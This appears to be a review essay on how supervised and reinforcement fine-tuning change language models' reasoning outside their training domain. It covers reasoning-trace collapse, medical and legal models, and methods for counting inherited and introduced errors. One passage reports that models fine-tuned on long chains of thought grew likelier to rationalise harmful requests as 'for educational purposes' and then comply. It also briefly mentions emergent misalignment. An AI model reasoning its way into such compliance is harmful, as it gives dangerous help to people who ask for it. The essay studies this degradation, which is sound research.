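The models' starting points may explain part of this. Seven of the nine SFT models started from instruction-tuned models, whereas all six RL models started from base models that had only been pretrained. An instruction-tuned model can lose some of its ability to follow instructions, while a base model has less of that ability to lose and may benefit from any practice at answering questions.

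### The same problems, taught two ways

To remove such differences, Huan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model, Qwen3-14B-Base, separately with SFT and RL on about 47,000 mathematics problems. The model had only been pretrained. For SFT, a larger Qwen model generated solutions with a long chain of thought, and the team kept those with the right answer. For RL, the model generated its own solutions and was rewarded for each correct answer.

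The team summarised the results with a transferability index. For each test, they divided the change in score by the base model's score, which gives a relative gain. They averaged these gains within each group of tests and then divided by the average for mathematics:

TI(non-reasoning) = 100 × (average relative gain on non-reasoning tests) / (average relative gain on mathematics tests)

An index of 100 means the model made the same relative gain on the other group as in mathematics. A negative index means it got better at mathematics and worse at the other tasks.

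| | Base | After SFT | Relative gain | After RL | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | −83% | 28.2 | +182% |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | −44% | 74.0 | +9% |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | −39% | 70.0 | +1% |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | −94% | 40.7 | +14% |

*Scores in per cent on the four non-reasoning tests, from Huan and colleagues, with the relative gains worked out from them.*

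The SFT model's relative gains average −64.75% here and +157.05% in mathematics, so its index is −41.2. The RL model's gains average +51.62% and +175.89%, so its index is +29.3.

The evidence that SFT did harm is much stronger than the evidence that RL helped, even though these two numbers make the methods look like near opposites. CoQA accounts for 88% of the RL model's gain because the base model scored only 10.0% there, and any improvement on so low a score is large in relative terms. Without CoQA, the RL index falls to about +5, while the SFT index hardly changes, moving to −37.

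Dividing by the gain in mathematics can also mislead. The team trained another SFT model on solutions that the larger model had written without a long chain of thought. Its index was −250.2, about six times worse than −41.2, even though it lost less on the non-reasoning tests (45% on average, compared with 65%). The index was worse because the loss is divided by the gain in mathematics, which was only 18%.

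The SFT model may have kept more of its ability than some of its scores suggest. HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would score about 50%, and poor judgment alone can't explain a score of 2.3%. The model probably wrote something that the scoring program couldn't recognize as an answer. That would still be a defect in a product, but a developer could fix it more easily than a loss of reasoning.

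The index is even less useful for the "other reasoning" group. The published index values don't match the published scores, and the RL model's average is given as 60.0% when it should be 51.0%. Recalculating gives an index of about 86 for SFT and 84 for RL, so the two methods appear to transfer about equally well. But that result depends on one planning test, ACPBench, where the base model scored 10.7% and the fine-tuned models scored 68.6% and 65.4%, relative gains of more than 500%. The planning questions were multiple-choice, and the base model may have scored low partly because it failed to give its answers in the required form.

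Without the planning test, the SFT index is about zero and the RL index is 15. The SFT model improved in science, from 42.6% to 55.9%, but got worse at programming, from 29.7% to 21.9%, and slightly worse on the healthcare exam. The RL model improved on all three. In this experiment, RL did transfer better to other reasoning tasks, but the index obscures how modest the advantage was.

### How far training moves a model

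Huan and colleagues looked for the cause inside the models. Each layer of a model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a representation. The team used principal component analysis to find the two directions in which representations vary most, then measured how far the average representation moved along them during fine-tuning. On mathematics questions, it moved 8.5 units for the RL model and 19.2 for the SFT model.

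They also compared the models' predictions. At each point in a text, a model gives every possible next token t a probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities, P, is from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log [P(t) / Q(t)]

The KL divergence between two distributions is 0 if they are identical. On the instruction-following test, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.019 for the RL model and 0.283 for the SFT model trained without a long chain of thought.

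In one example, the models had to write a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets. The RL model's text contained 14 tokens that the base model would have ranked differently, such as the brackets and the word "write". The SFT model's text contained 158, including "Hmm", "Alternatively" and six instances of "Wait". It reproduced patterns from solving mathematics problems that did not help with the email.

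The drift measurements are consistent with RL making smaller and better-aimed changes, but they don't predict the damage well. On the non-reasoning tasks, the representations of the RL model and the SFT model with long chains of thought moved almost the same distance (36.9 and 38.2 units), but the models' average scores were 53.2% and 21.1%. The other SFT model's representations moved 113.7 units, and it scored 29.0%. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model's weights, was 50 times as large for SFT as for RL, so some of the drift could come from that setting rather than from the method.

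*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested the same 14-billion-parameter models on five skills: calculating, listing all cases, following a process through its steps, recalling facts and finding errors in a solution. The RL model's results were fairly even across the five. In mathematics, the SFT model scored below its base model in calculating, following a process and, most of all, recalling facts. Its average on the mathematics tests had still risen from about 28% to 50%, so an overall score can hide such losses. The study shares models and one researcher with the first study, so it adds detail rather than independent confirmation.

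It also reports that SFT and RL changed about 98% of the model's parameters, by almost the same total amount, and concludes that the goal of the training matters more than the size of the change. These figures need checking. The paper gives the number of changed parameters as 1.44 billion, which is only a tenth of a model this size, and the totals are surprisingly similar given how different the learning rates were.

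### What happens with longer training

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that earlier experiments often stopped too soon. They trained the same base model on 20,480 mathematics problems, paired with long chains of thought in which a larger Qwen model had reached the right answers. After one epoch (one pass through the data), they found much the same pattern as the earlier experiments. The model improved greatly at mathematics but little at programming and science, and it followed instructions less well than before training.

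When training continued to eight epochs, scores outside mathematics typically fell at first, then recovered and finally rose above the base model's level. By the end, the model's score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on LiveCodeBench, the programming test, and from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA-Diamond, the science test. Instruction following also improved slightly, from 64.2% to 68.9%.

Early in training, the model's answers became very long, and it kept exploring paths that led nowhere. Later its answers grew shorter and more accurate. Ren and colleagues think that a model first copies the look of long reasoning, including its wordiness, and only later learns to use it. Results were similar with code-based training data and with two other model families, though the progression was less regular in one family.

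This is strong evidence against the claim that SFT inherently can't transfer, but it is weaker as an explanation of the earlier result. Huan and colleagues trained for 1.5 epochs, but on more than twice as many problems and in larger batches. Their model processed about 70,000 solutions, which is more than the 20,000 in one epoch of the later study, where the early losses appeared, but fewer than the 164,000 in eight epochs, where the model recovered.

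The two teams also got different scores for the base model before fine-tuning. One measured 60.4% on the MATH500 test and 35.7% on HaluEval, and the other measured 77.8% and 54.7%. Differences in prompts and scoring can therefore change a result by nearly 20 points. The collapse on HaluEval did not recur in the later study, where a model trained for a single epoch with smaller batches scored 75.2%. This supports the suspicion that the 2.3% was due more to the form of the answers than to the model's judgment.

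For specialised products, the larger gap in the evidence is that Ren and colleagues started from models that had only been pretrained. They chose these models to study newly learned abilities rather than the loss of old ones, but companies more often fine-tune instruction-tuned models. Improving on a pretrained model is easier than keeping everything an instruction-tuned model could do.

### Data, capability and safety

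The benefits of longer training depended on the solutions in the training data. Ren and colleagues trained more copies of the model on other data for the same eight epochs.

| Training data | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, long chains of thought | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same, chains of thought removed | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
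| The same problems, human solutions of mixed quality | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, long chains of thought | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

*Percentage scores of Qwen3-14B-Base after eight epochs of SFT on different data, from Ren and colleagues.*

The human solutions were short and sometimes left out steps. Training on them made the model worse at everything in the table, including mathematics, and almost halved its programming score. Training for more epochs brought little or no recovery. InternLM2.5-20B, from a different developer, also got worse. Its programming score fell from 17.6% to 3.9% with the human solutions and stayed about level, at 17.9%, with the short machine-written ones. This suggests that the Qwen result isn't only due to a Qwen model learning more easily from text that another Qwen model wrote.

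The Countdown result is the most surprising because the game needs only basic arithmetic. The data contain almost no mathematical knowledge, yet the model improved in mathematics, programming and science. It had probably learned to try something, check it and go back if it fails. This agrees with the experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which practice on string problems improved Countdown scores, although their training used RL. Weaker models benefited less. InternLM2.5-20B gained less than one point on MATH500 from Countdown, despite being larger than the Qwen model.

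Capability mattered for the ordinary mathematics data too. Of four Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the largest improved across many domains. The smallest gained little or got worse on every test, even in mathematics, and kept writing overlong answers. Models also did not always recover every ability. InternLM2.5-20B improved in science and programming, but its instruction-following score was still lower after eight epochs (46.9%) than before training (51.1%).

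All three models that the team tested on 300 harmful requests became less safe after training on long chains of thought. The base models often refused in a sentence or two, while the trained models were more likely to reason their way to an excuse, such as that the information was "for educational purposes", and then comply. Training on the same data without the chains of thought did much less damage. In the 14-billion-parameter model, a search for typical phrases flagged such excuses in 67.3% of responses after training with chains of thought, 31.0% after training without them and 6.3% before training. None of the training problems were related to harmful requests, and tests of mathematics, science or programming would not have shown the change.

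### Reasoning models that stop reasoning

The training data discussed so far included reasoning, but a company's own data usually consist of questions and finished answers. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) studied how fine-tuning on such data affects reasoning models, which normally write their chain of thought between two special markers before the answer. They call the gradual loss of complete, non-empty chains of thought during fine-tuning "reasoning-trace collapse".

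The cause lies in what SFT rewards. The training loss adds up a penalty for each token y in the example:

loss = −Σ mₜ log p(yₜ | everything before it)

The loss weight mₜ is normally 1 for every token the model should learn to write. If a training example has nothing between the reasoning markers, or has no markers, the model lowers its loss by reproducing that format. It then learns to skip the reasoning as well as learning the new subject.

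The researchers fine-tuned four reasoning models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions. Afterward, two of them, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, no longer wrote any valid chains of thought on these questions. Yet their share of correct answers had risen to between 50% and 57%, so a developer who checked only the answers would have thought the fine-tuning had succeeded.

The habit spread to school-level mathematics problems that the training hadn't touched. With its default format, Qwen3-8B wrote a valid chain of thought for only 60% of these problems. It got 98% of those right, but only 80% of all the problems. The two figures imply that it answered about 53% correctly when it had no valid chain of thought:

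0.60 × 98% + 0.40 × 53% ≈ 80%

This suggests that the model could still reason but often failed to start. The problems it answered without reasoning may also have been harder, so the missing steps may not explain the whole gap. A complete chain of thought also doesn't prove that the answer depended on it.

Small changes to the format of the training examples had large effects. Llama-R1-8B lost all its valid reasoning on chemistry when the examples left out the markers, but kept 71% of it when they contained an empty pair. On the school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B kept more of its valid reasoning without the markers than with an empty pair. Olmo-3-7B failed differently, starting chains of thought that it didn't properly finish.

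Twist and colleagues tested two kinds of remedy. Loss masking sets mₜ to 0 for the empty reasoning, so the model isn't rewarded for skipping its reasoning. In distillation, a stronger model (GPT-5-mini) writes a chain of thought for every training example.

Masking kept much more of the reasoning in Qwen3-8B, Nemotron-7B and Llama-R1-8B, but Qwen3-8B reached only 44% to 47% on chemistry with masking, compared with 55% with distillation, and masking made Llama-R1-8B worse at school mathematics. Distillation kept valid reasoning near 100% on all three tests for Llama-R1-8B. For Olmo-3-7B it was the worst option, leaving valid chains of thought on only 22% of the school mathematics problems, compared with 69% for the better form of masking. That gap is large, but small differences between the methods mean little because each test had 256 questions and each setting had two training runs.

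### Studies that found almost no loss

Other studies of narrow fine-tuning report little loss of general ability. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026) adapted two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, to German law with about 24,000 machine-written questions and answers. Gemma's score on open questions about the German Civil Code rose from 36.8% to 76.4%. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 71.6% to 71.0%, and its score on ARC, a set of school science questions, rose slightly. Llama's scores on these general tests changed by less than two points.

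Abed, Lukic and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks*, found the same with a programming dataset. Training their main model, the small phi-2, on 25,000 examples raised its score on a standard programming test from 45.7% to 56.1%. In a separate table, which doesn't name the model, the MMLU score fell from 54.37% to 54.14%, and the score on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, fell from 55.88% to 55.50%.

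Both teams used forms of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which may have limited the damage. LoRA freezes the model's original numbers and trains a small addition to each table of numbers. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, which the German-law study used, LoRA adds the product of two smaller tables, one with 16 columns and one with 16 rows, which together hold about 131,000 numbers. This restricts how a model can change, but it doesn't guarantee that old behaviour survives. Twist and colleagues also used LoRA, with the same learning rate as the German-law study, and still saw reasoning disappear.

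The choice of tests may also help explain the good results. MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag would show whether a model had forgotten most of what it knew, and these results are good evidence that this did not happen. But the tests are much less suited to detecting a subtle loss of reasoning.

Testers usually score all three by checking which of the given options the model assigns the highest probability. The model writes no reasoning in such a test, so a reasoning model could stop writing chains of thought without affecting its score. Listing the options also removes one of the hardest parts of an everyday question. A model choosing between "drive" and "walk" doesn't have to notice for itself that something is wrong with the question, as it would have to with an impossible engineering problem.

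Averages also dilute rare errors. Suppose that 2% of the questions in a test depend on noticing an unstated constraint, and fine-tuning lowers the model's success on them from 100% to 50%. The total score falls by one point, which is less than the margin of error of about three points for a score near 50% on a 1,000-question test. An unchanged average can also hide errors that fine-tuning introduced. Neither team counted these, but a study of fine-tuning for tool use did.

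The German-law study offers weak evidence that multiple-choice tests can miss such losses. The team also trained Llama on simpler, model-written questions with little quality control. Its score on open questions about legal documents fell from 43.0% to 35.4%. On multiple-choice questions from the same collection of documents, it fell by one point, and on MMLU and ARC by at most 0.7 points. With 732 open questions, a drop of nearly eight points is unlikely to be due to chance. The drop may reflect a change in how the model wrote its answers rather than in how it reasoned, but in either case the multiple-choice scores barely changed.

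Bashir and colleagues' results support their conclusion that their better data caused no catastrophic forgetting. Like Abed and colleagues, they also claim more broadly that their training preserves general capabilities. But neither study tested edited puzzles, matched pairs of everyday questions or long generated problems, the kinds of question on which models do unexpectedly badly.

### Which training remedies have the best evidence

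The evidence is clearest for improving the solutions in the training data. Ren and colleagues kept the problems the same but changed the solutions, and the programming score was 20.4% after one kind of data and 55.1% after another. A program kept any solution with the right final answer, without examining the steps. This check is easy in mathematics, but no program can do it for most legal or medical questions. The German-law team used a second prompt to reject answers that the statute didn't support. This may have helped, but their better data also contained more varied and harder questions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the check. Long chains of thought also carry the safety risk described above.

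When developers fine-tune a reasoning model on data that contains no reasoning, loss masking is the easiest remedy to try because it needs no new data. It worked to some degree in three of the four models. The results for Olmo-3-7B show why developers have to count valid chains of thought after training instead of assuming that a remedy has worked.

Longer training helps when the data are good and the model is capable enough. Repetition seems to matter more than the number of training steps. With 640 steps, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on the science test, while one pass through 20,480 examples gave 46.8%. Eight passes through all 20,480 examples, with larger batches, gave 63.3%. The German-law team made seven passes through their training data, which might partly explain why they found so little damage, though they didn't compare shorter runs.

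Either raising or lowering the learning rate can make results worse. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, lowering it made the weak transfer after one epoch even weaker, probably because the model had learned less by then. Doubling it and holding it constant for 16 epochs damaged performance in most areas, including mathematics. With the original rate and a gradual reduction towards the end, 16 epochs did no harm on most tests. Ren and colleagues also cite a 2026 conference paper in which Lin and colleagues revisit fine-tuning for specific domains and conclude, in the words of its title, that "SFT doesn't always hurt general capabilities".

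The evidence favoring RL over SFT is less settled than the first comparison suggested. Huan and colleagues found that RL preserved more of the model's abilities than SFT from the same starting model, and a second pair of models gave a similar result. But when Ren and colleagues used the same problems, batch size and number of updates for both methods, SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, and the results for general abilities were mixed. This doesn't show that SFT is better in general, because the amount of computation differed and RL results depend heavily on the reward design.

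RL also takes a lot of compute. In the first study, the model wrote 16 solutions for each problem in a batch, or more than a million in the whole run if the stated batch size of 512 counts problems. RL needs a reliable way to score answers, too. It may be worthwhile for a company that can write a program to check its model's work. Otherwise, the company would have to rely on people or another model to do the scoring.

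There is little direct evidence that mixing general examples into specialised data prevents losses in other domains. Huan and colleagues trained one SFT model on 232,000 examples from several fields, including mathematics, chemistry and business. The variety did not prevent a loss on non-reasoning tasks, where the model's index was −56.6, while an RL model trained on the same collection scored +38.9. Because the index depends on each model's gain in mathematics, we can't tell from it whether the mixed data did better or worse than mathematics alone. A fairer test would add ordinary conversations and instructions to one company's data, keep everything else the same, and compare both versions with the base model on questions from outside the domain.

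## Whether a specialised model inherits its base model's errors

The argument that specialised models inherit their base models' errors begins with the premise that general models make reasoning errors on easy questions. A company's fine-tuning data, on tax law for example, rarely contain questions that expose these errors, so fine-tuning doesn't correct them. The developer doesn't notice them because the test questions come from the same domain as the training data.

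In 2021, a large group of Stanford researchers introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that others adapt to many uses. They also warned of "homogenization", the risk that thousands of products built from the same few models could all share those models' defects, but they did not measure this effect.

Whether a specialised model has an error to inherit depends on which base model the company chooses. Claude Opus 5 accepted 19 of 20 impossible steel beams, but GPT-6 Astra rejected all 20, so a product built on Astra would not inherit this error. Most of the specialised models that researchers have tested are built on much smaller open models, which have more errors to pass on.

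The third step is the weakest, because training can also change a model's answers to questions unlike those in the training data. Fine-tuning on the game Countdown improved one model's science scores, while fine-tuning on chemistry answers made another model skip its reasoning on school mathematics. (Narrow fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment, but this affects its conduct rather than its logic.) Fine-tuning may therefore remove old errors that the training data don't address, and the new errors it introduces may outnumber the old ones that remain.

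### Counting errors before and after fine-tuning

A direct test compares the two models' answers question by question and sorts the errors into inherited, introduced and repaired ones. (A repaired error is one that only the base model makes.)

Few studies publish the counts this requires, but *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues, 2026) does. The team wanted small models to plan which software tools to call when someone asks about industrial equipment, such as a chiller. Normally the prompt has to describe every available tool. To make those descriptions unnecessary, the team fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3-4B, on 1,741 examples. They used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen base model at lower numerical precision.

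Training improved the model's choice of tools in the target domain. On a scale from 0 to 1, the fine-tuned Gemma scored 0.64 without the descriptions, while the base model scored 0.47 with them.

The team also gave the models 100 multiple-choice questions from three general tests, MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. Gemma's score fell from 84 to 67. It missed 21 questions that it had answered correctly before and correctly answered four that it had missed. It answered 63 questions correctly both times and 12 incorrectly both times.

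| | Fine-tuned model right | Fine-tuned model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model right (84) | 63 | 21 introduced |
| Base model wrong (16) | 4 repaired | 12 inherited |

*Gemma's answers to the 100 questions, worked out from the totals that Shemla and colleagues report.*

Three quarters of the base model's errors remained after fine-tuning, as the inheritance argument predicts. But 21 of the fine-tuned model's 33 errors were new, so a buyer who checked only for the base model's known errors would have missed almost two thirds of the total.

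Even the four repairs may be due to chance. Each question had four options, so a model that guessed on all 16 would get about four right.

The 12 inherited errors are also weaker evidence than they look, because some questions are hard for every model. An unrelated model with a similar score might have failed most of the same 16 questions. To show that an error comes from the base model, a tester would need to compare the results with such a model's and check whether the base model and its fine-tuned version chose the same wrong option.

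Qwen3 did worse, falling from 75 to 46. Shemla and colleagues don't report how many of its 54 errors after fine-tuning were inherited and how many were new, but at least 29 must be new because the base model made only 25. Each of those 25 that fine-tuning repaired would add one to the number of new errors.

The fall in Gemma's score is too large to be luck. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 21 losses to 4 gains would occur less than once in a thousand tries. The exact counts are less certain, because most results come from a single training run. The base model scored 84 at its normal precision and 87 at the lower precision used for training, so at least three answers changed without any fine-tuning.

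Some of the new errors may not be reasoning errors. The models had to think step by step and choose an option within 512 tokens, and a model that had learned to write long tool plans might have reached the limit before answering. After fine-tuning, Qwen3 scored 27% on HellaSwag and 25% on questions about logical fallacies, which is about what guessing would give. The base model scored 75% on the fallacy questions, but the percentages suggest that there were only eight of them and that the number of correct answers fell from six to two.

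These general tests also don't target the errors that the inheritance argument is about. The study shows that fine-tuning can improve a small model's score in the target domain while introducing many errors outside it. It remains untested whether a model that recommends walking to the car wash would still do so after learning to plan tool calls.

### Biases that depend on pretraining

Another approach is to test whether models with the same base but different fine-tuning make similar errors. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) did this for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgment. Song and colleagues cite the study in their survey as evidence that models inherit biases from their pretraining data.

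Each bias test compares a model's answers to a neutral prompt and a slanted one. In a test of anchoring, the neutral prompt asks what percentage of a budget to allocate. The slanted prompt first asks whether the model will allocate more than 74%. The difference between the average answers gives a score from −1 to 1, where 0 means the slant had no systematic effect.

The researchers used two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had fine-tuned them on different instruction data. They fine-tuned each base model separately on each of the two datasets, a procedure they call cross-tuning. They repeated every combination with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, producing 12 fine-tuned models. Biases that come from the instruction data should be similar in models trained on the same data, while biases that come from pretraining should be similar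 in models that share a base model.

To compare the two explanations, the researchers grouped the models first by starting point and then by instruction data, and measured how distinct the groups were. One of their measures was the silhouette score. For each model, it uses the average distance a to the other models in its group and the average distance b to those in the other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

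A score near 1 means the groups are compact and well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap. Grouping by starting point gave 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and grouping at random 0.014. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

Pretraining therefore mattered more than instruction data, but 0.104 is still a low score. Models with the same pretraining were only about 11% closer to each other than to the rest, compared with 4% for models that shared instruction data. These differences are too small to support Itzhak and colleagues' claim that models "overwhelmingly retain" the biases of their pretraining. Even repeating the same training didn't reliably reproduce the same biases. For OLMo, the average scores over three seeds had a correlation of 0.49 with those of the developers' own fine-tuned version. For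 T5, the correlation was 0.59. Some of that mismatch may come from the researchers' training method, which used less compute.

The results also complicate the idea that a specialised model inherits its base model's errors. The paper gives separate scores for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true.

| | OLMo before | OLMo after | T5 before | T5 after |
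|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

*Belief-bias scores before and after the developers' own instruction tuning, from Itzhak and colleagues.*

Neither OLMo nor T5 showed much belief bias before fine-tuning, so in a question-by-question comparison, the mistakes that appeared afterwards would count as introduced by fine-tuning. But after the researchers swapped the instruction data, most of the OLMo models still had negative bias scores on valid arguments, and most of the T5 models still had positive ones. Itzhak and colleagues attribute this to "latent bias", a tendency that a model acquires in pretraining but shows only after fine-tuning.

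If that is right, testing the base model won't reveal every weakness that its specialised versions will share. A simpler explanation for the near-zero scores is that models that follow instructions poorly answer these questions almost at random, so no bias can appear. Either way, the result fits an earlier study, *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), which found stronger biases in the instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3, Mistral and T5 models.

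The cross-tuning experiment can't separate the effects of pretraining data from those of model design, because OLMo and T5 differ in both. It therefore doesn't establish the survey's claim that the biases come from the pretraining data. Both sets of instruction data were also broad. A useful follow-up would repeat the design with two narrow datasets, such as contracts and medical notes, and replace the bias tests with matched pairs of everyday questions.

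In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) compared general and medical versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 as they processed medical articles. Within each family, the versions activated largely the same internal units and had very similar parameters. Much of a base model's behaviour, including its errors, therefore plausibly survives fine-tuning, but the team didn't test for errors. Small internal changes can also have large effects. Switching off the top 1% of the units the team had identified reduced performance on medical tests by 20% on average.

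### Medical models compared with their base models

Many specialised medical models have public base models. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared pairs such as OpenBioLLM-70B and its base model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, to test whether medical training helped. Nearly all the medical language models failed to improve consistently on their base models. According to the paper, testing every model with one fixed prompt can make medical training look more useful than it is. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports similarly small gains on questions about real clinical notes.

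Newer comparisons look at particular skills. Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, tested 17 models, including six medical models and the base models they came from. The questions used the vital signs of 200 patients. Some asked for a single reading or a calculation, such as average blood pressure. Others asked when a patient's heart rate first passed a threshold, or how many readings were abnormal. (The paper gives the total as 1,624 questions, but the numbers in its table add up to 1,424.)

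Most models could look up a reading with more than 85% accuracy, but some scored below 15% on comparing or counting readings. Medical fine-tuning reduced accuracy by more than 30% in some cases. A drop that large means the medical model missed many questions that its base model had answered correctly, so fine-tuning had introduced errors. These errors occurred in the medical domain itself, on a skill that medical knowledge exams hardly test. But the scoring program accepted only exact answers, so a medical model would also have lost points if it had become worse at giving its answers in the required form.

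*Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) found that medical training had no consistent effect on a model's sensitivity to wording. The study tested 16 general and medical models from the same families on reworded versions of 200 medical questions. Rewording can change a question's medical meaning, and many similarity measures would miss the change because they rate "has chest pain" and "denies chest pain" as similar. The researchers therefore used a language model to check that the original and reworded questions logically implied each other, followed by a second automatic check and an audit by a clinical expert. Some medical models were among the least sensitive to rewording, but others were not. A developer therefore can't assume that medical training will fix a base model's sensitivity to wording or make it worse.

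Weaknesses also persisted in models that take images as well as text. *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (2026) compared base models with their medical versions and found that any gains were limited to simpler diagnostic tasks. On tasks that required clinical knowledge, accuracy was often close to chance. This may be due to missing knowledge or poor vision rather than faulty reasoning.

However, one result suggests that narrow training can improve reasoning within the target domain, or at least make it more persuasive. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) compared 50 pairs of predictions from a base model and its fine-tuned version. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wasn't told which model wrote which answer, preferred the fine-tuned model's clinical reasoning in 78% of cases. The fine-tuned model wrote more detailed explanations, though, and Gemini rated their quality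 without checking the logic of each step. The comparison included no questions from outside the target domain.

These studies compare scores for whole tests or tasks. The tool-use study's counts make it possible to sort individual answers into inherited, repaired and introduced errors, but none of the results described here does this.

### Altered clinical cases

Tests of inflexible reasoning would be well suited to checking whether a specialised model inherits its base model's errors, because they target a known type of error. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek et al., 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a set of 100 multiple-choice questions in which a familiar clue suggests the wrong answer. In one question, a patient takes a blood thinner, which usually makes doctors think of bleeding in the brain, but this patient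 was born without a brain. In another, o1 recommended measuring blood pressure on the forehead with a specialised cuff that doesn't exist.

Five physicians averaged 66%, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52% and o1 scored 48%. The physicians could also be misled by the familiar clues. Most of them chose the wrong answer on 20 of the questions, and DeepSeek-R1 reliably got nine of those right.

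The medical models Medalpaca and Meditron scored close to 0%. Blind guessing would have scored higher, so this result doesn't prove that medical training makes reasoning more rigid. Kim and colleagues attribute the scores to answers that went off on tangents. Both models had done moderately well on ordinary medical exams, which had not revealed this serious weakness. The near-zero scores don't show whether the weakness came from the base model.

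*MedEinst* tested newer models in January 2026 on a much larger scale, with 5,383 pairs of cases. Each pair has an original case and an altered one in which the decisive evidence points to a different disease. A model shows the error being tested if it diagnoses the original correctly but repeats that diagnosis for the altered case.

| | Original right | Both right | Fell into the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
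| GPT-5 | 54.3 | 15.8 | 51.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6 | 11.0 | 60.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1 | 12.4 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3 | 11.9 | 43.5 |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 40.9 | 11.7 | 53.9 |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45.0 | 7.2 | 66.1 |
| Lingshu-32B (medical) | 27.7 | 6.2 | 54.2 |

*Results in per cent for seven of the models in* MedEinst*. The last column covers only pairs whose original case the model diagnosed correctly.*

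An ordinary score can hide this error. Of the five medical models, Baichuan-M2 did best on the original cases, so a hospital that tested only typical patients would choose it. MedGemma came first when the models were scored on both cases together, scoring close to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-32B.

The table doesn't compare any medical model with its own base model, so it doesn't show what medical training changed. The low scores on the original cases are also hard to interpret, because the designers chose cases in which the two leading diagnoses had nearly equal probabilities, and even a good doctor might miss many of them.

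How the question is asked may matter here too, as it did for the steel beams. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also served as judges when the test was built, and a pair was kept only if at least two of the three agreed that the altered case pointed to the new disease. Yet each model solved fewer than one pair in six when it had to make the diagnoses itself.

### General models in clinical use, and the gap in law

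Most tests of language models in medicine examine general models that doctors might use directly. They help establish whether base models make reasoning errors, which is the first step of the inheritance argument, but not how fine-tuning affects those errors. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) found that models repeatedly failed four kinds of clinical inference even when they had the relevant medical knowledge. Its conclusion that the models' architecture causes these failures is a hypothesis, because poor results alone can't show whether the cause is architecture or training.

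Models also have trouble deciding what information to seek. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports a ceiling of 68% on cases where models had to gather the information themselves. The paper suggests that models trained mainly on complete case descriptions get little practice at noticing missing information. If so, fine-tuning a model on finished case reports would leave this weakness in place or even reinforce it.

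The paper also calls the ceiling a structural limit that larger models alone are unlikely to overcome. Its own data give some reason to doubt this. Newer models did better, with a correlation of 0.51 between release date and performance, so the best score so far is a poor estimate of the best possible score.

For law, the closest evidence is Bashir and colleagues' comparison of German-law models with their base models, but it didn't track individual errors. A more direct test would use the method of the altered clinical cases. A lawyer could take a tenancy dispute in which the landlord gave notice in time, change one date so that the notice came too late, and give both versions to the base model and the fine-tuned one several times. If both models repeatedly accepted the late notice as valid but could state the deadline when asked, that would be evidence of an inherited reasoning error.

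## Detecting reasoning errors before and during deployment

Before releasing a specialised model, its developer can test it on chosen questions with known answers. After release, users choose the questions and there are no reference answers, so a detector has to rely on indirect signs of error in each reply. Both kinds of check work best inside the target domain, where the developer has plenty of examples, and can fail without warning outside it.

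### Testing the model before release

The most informative test is to ask the base model and the fine-tuned model the same questions, then sort the errors into those inherited from the base model, those introduced by fine-tuning and those repaired by it. The questions should come from inside the target domain, from its edge and from outside it.

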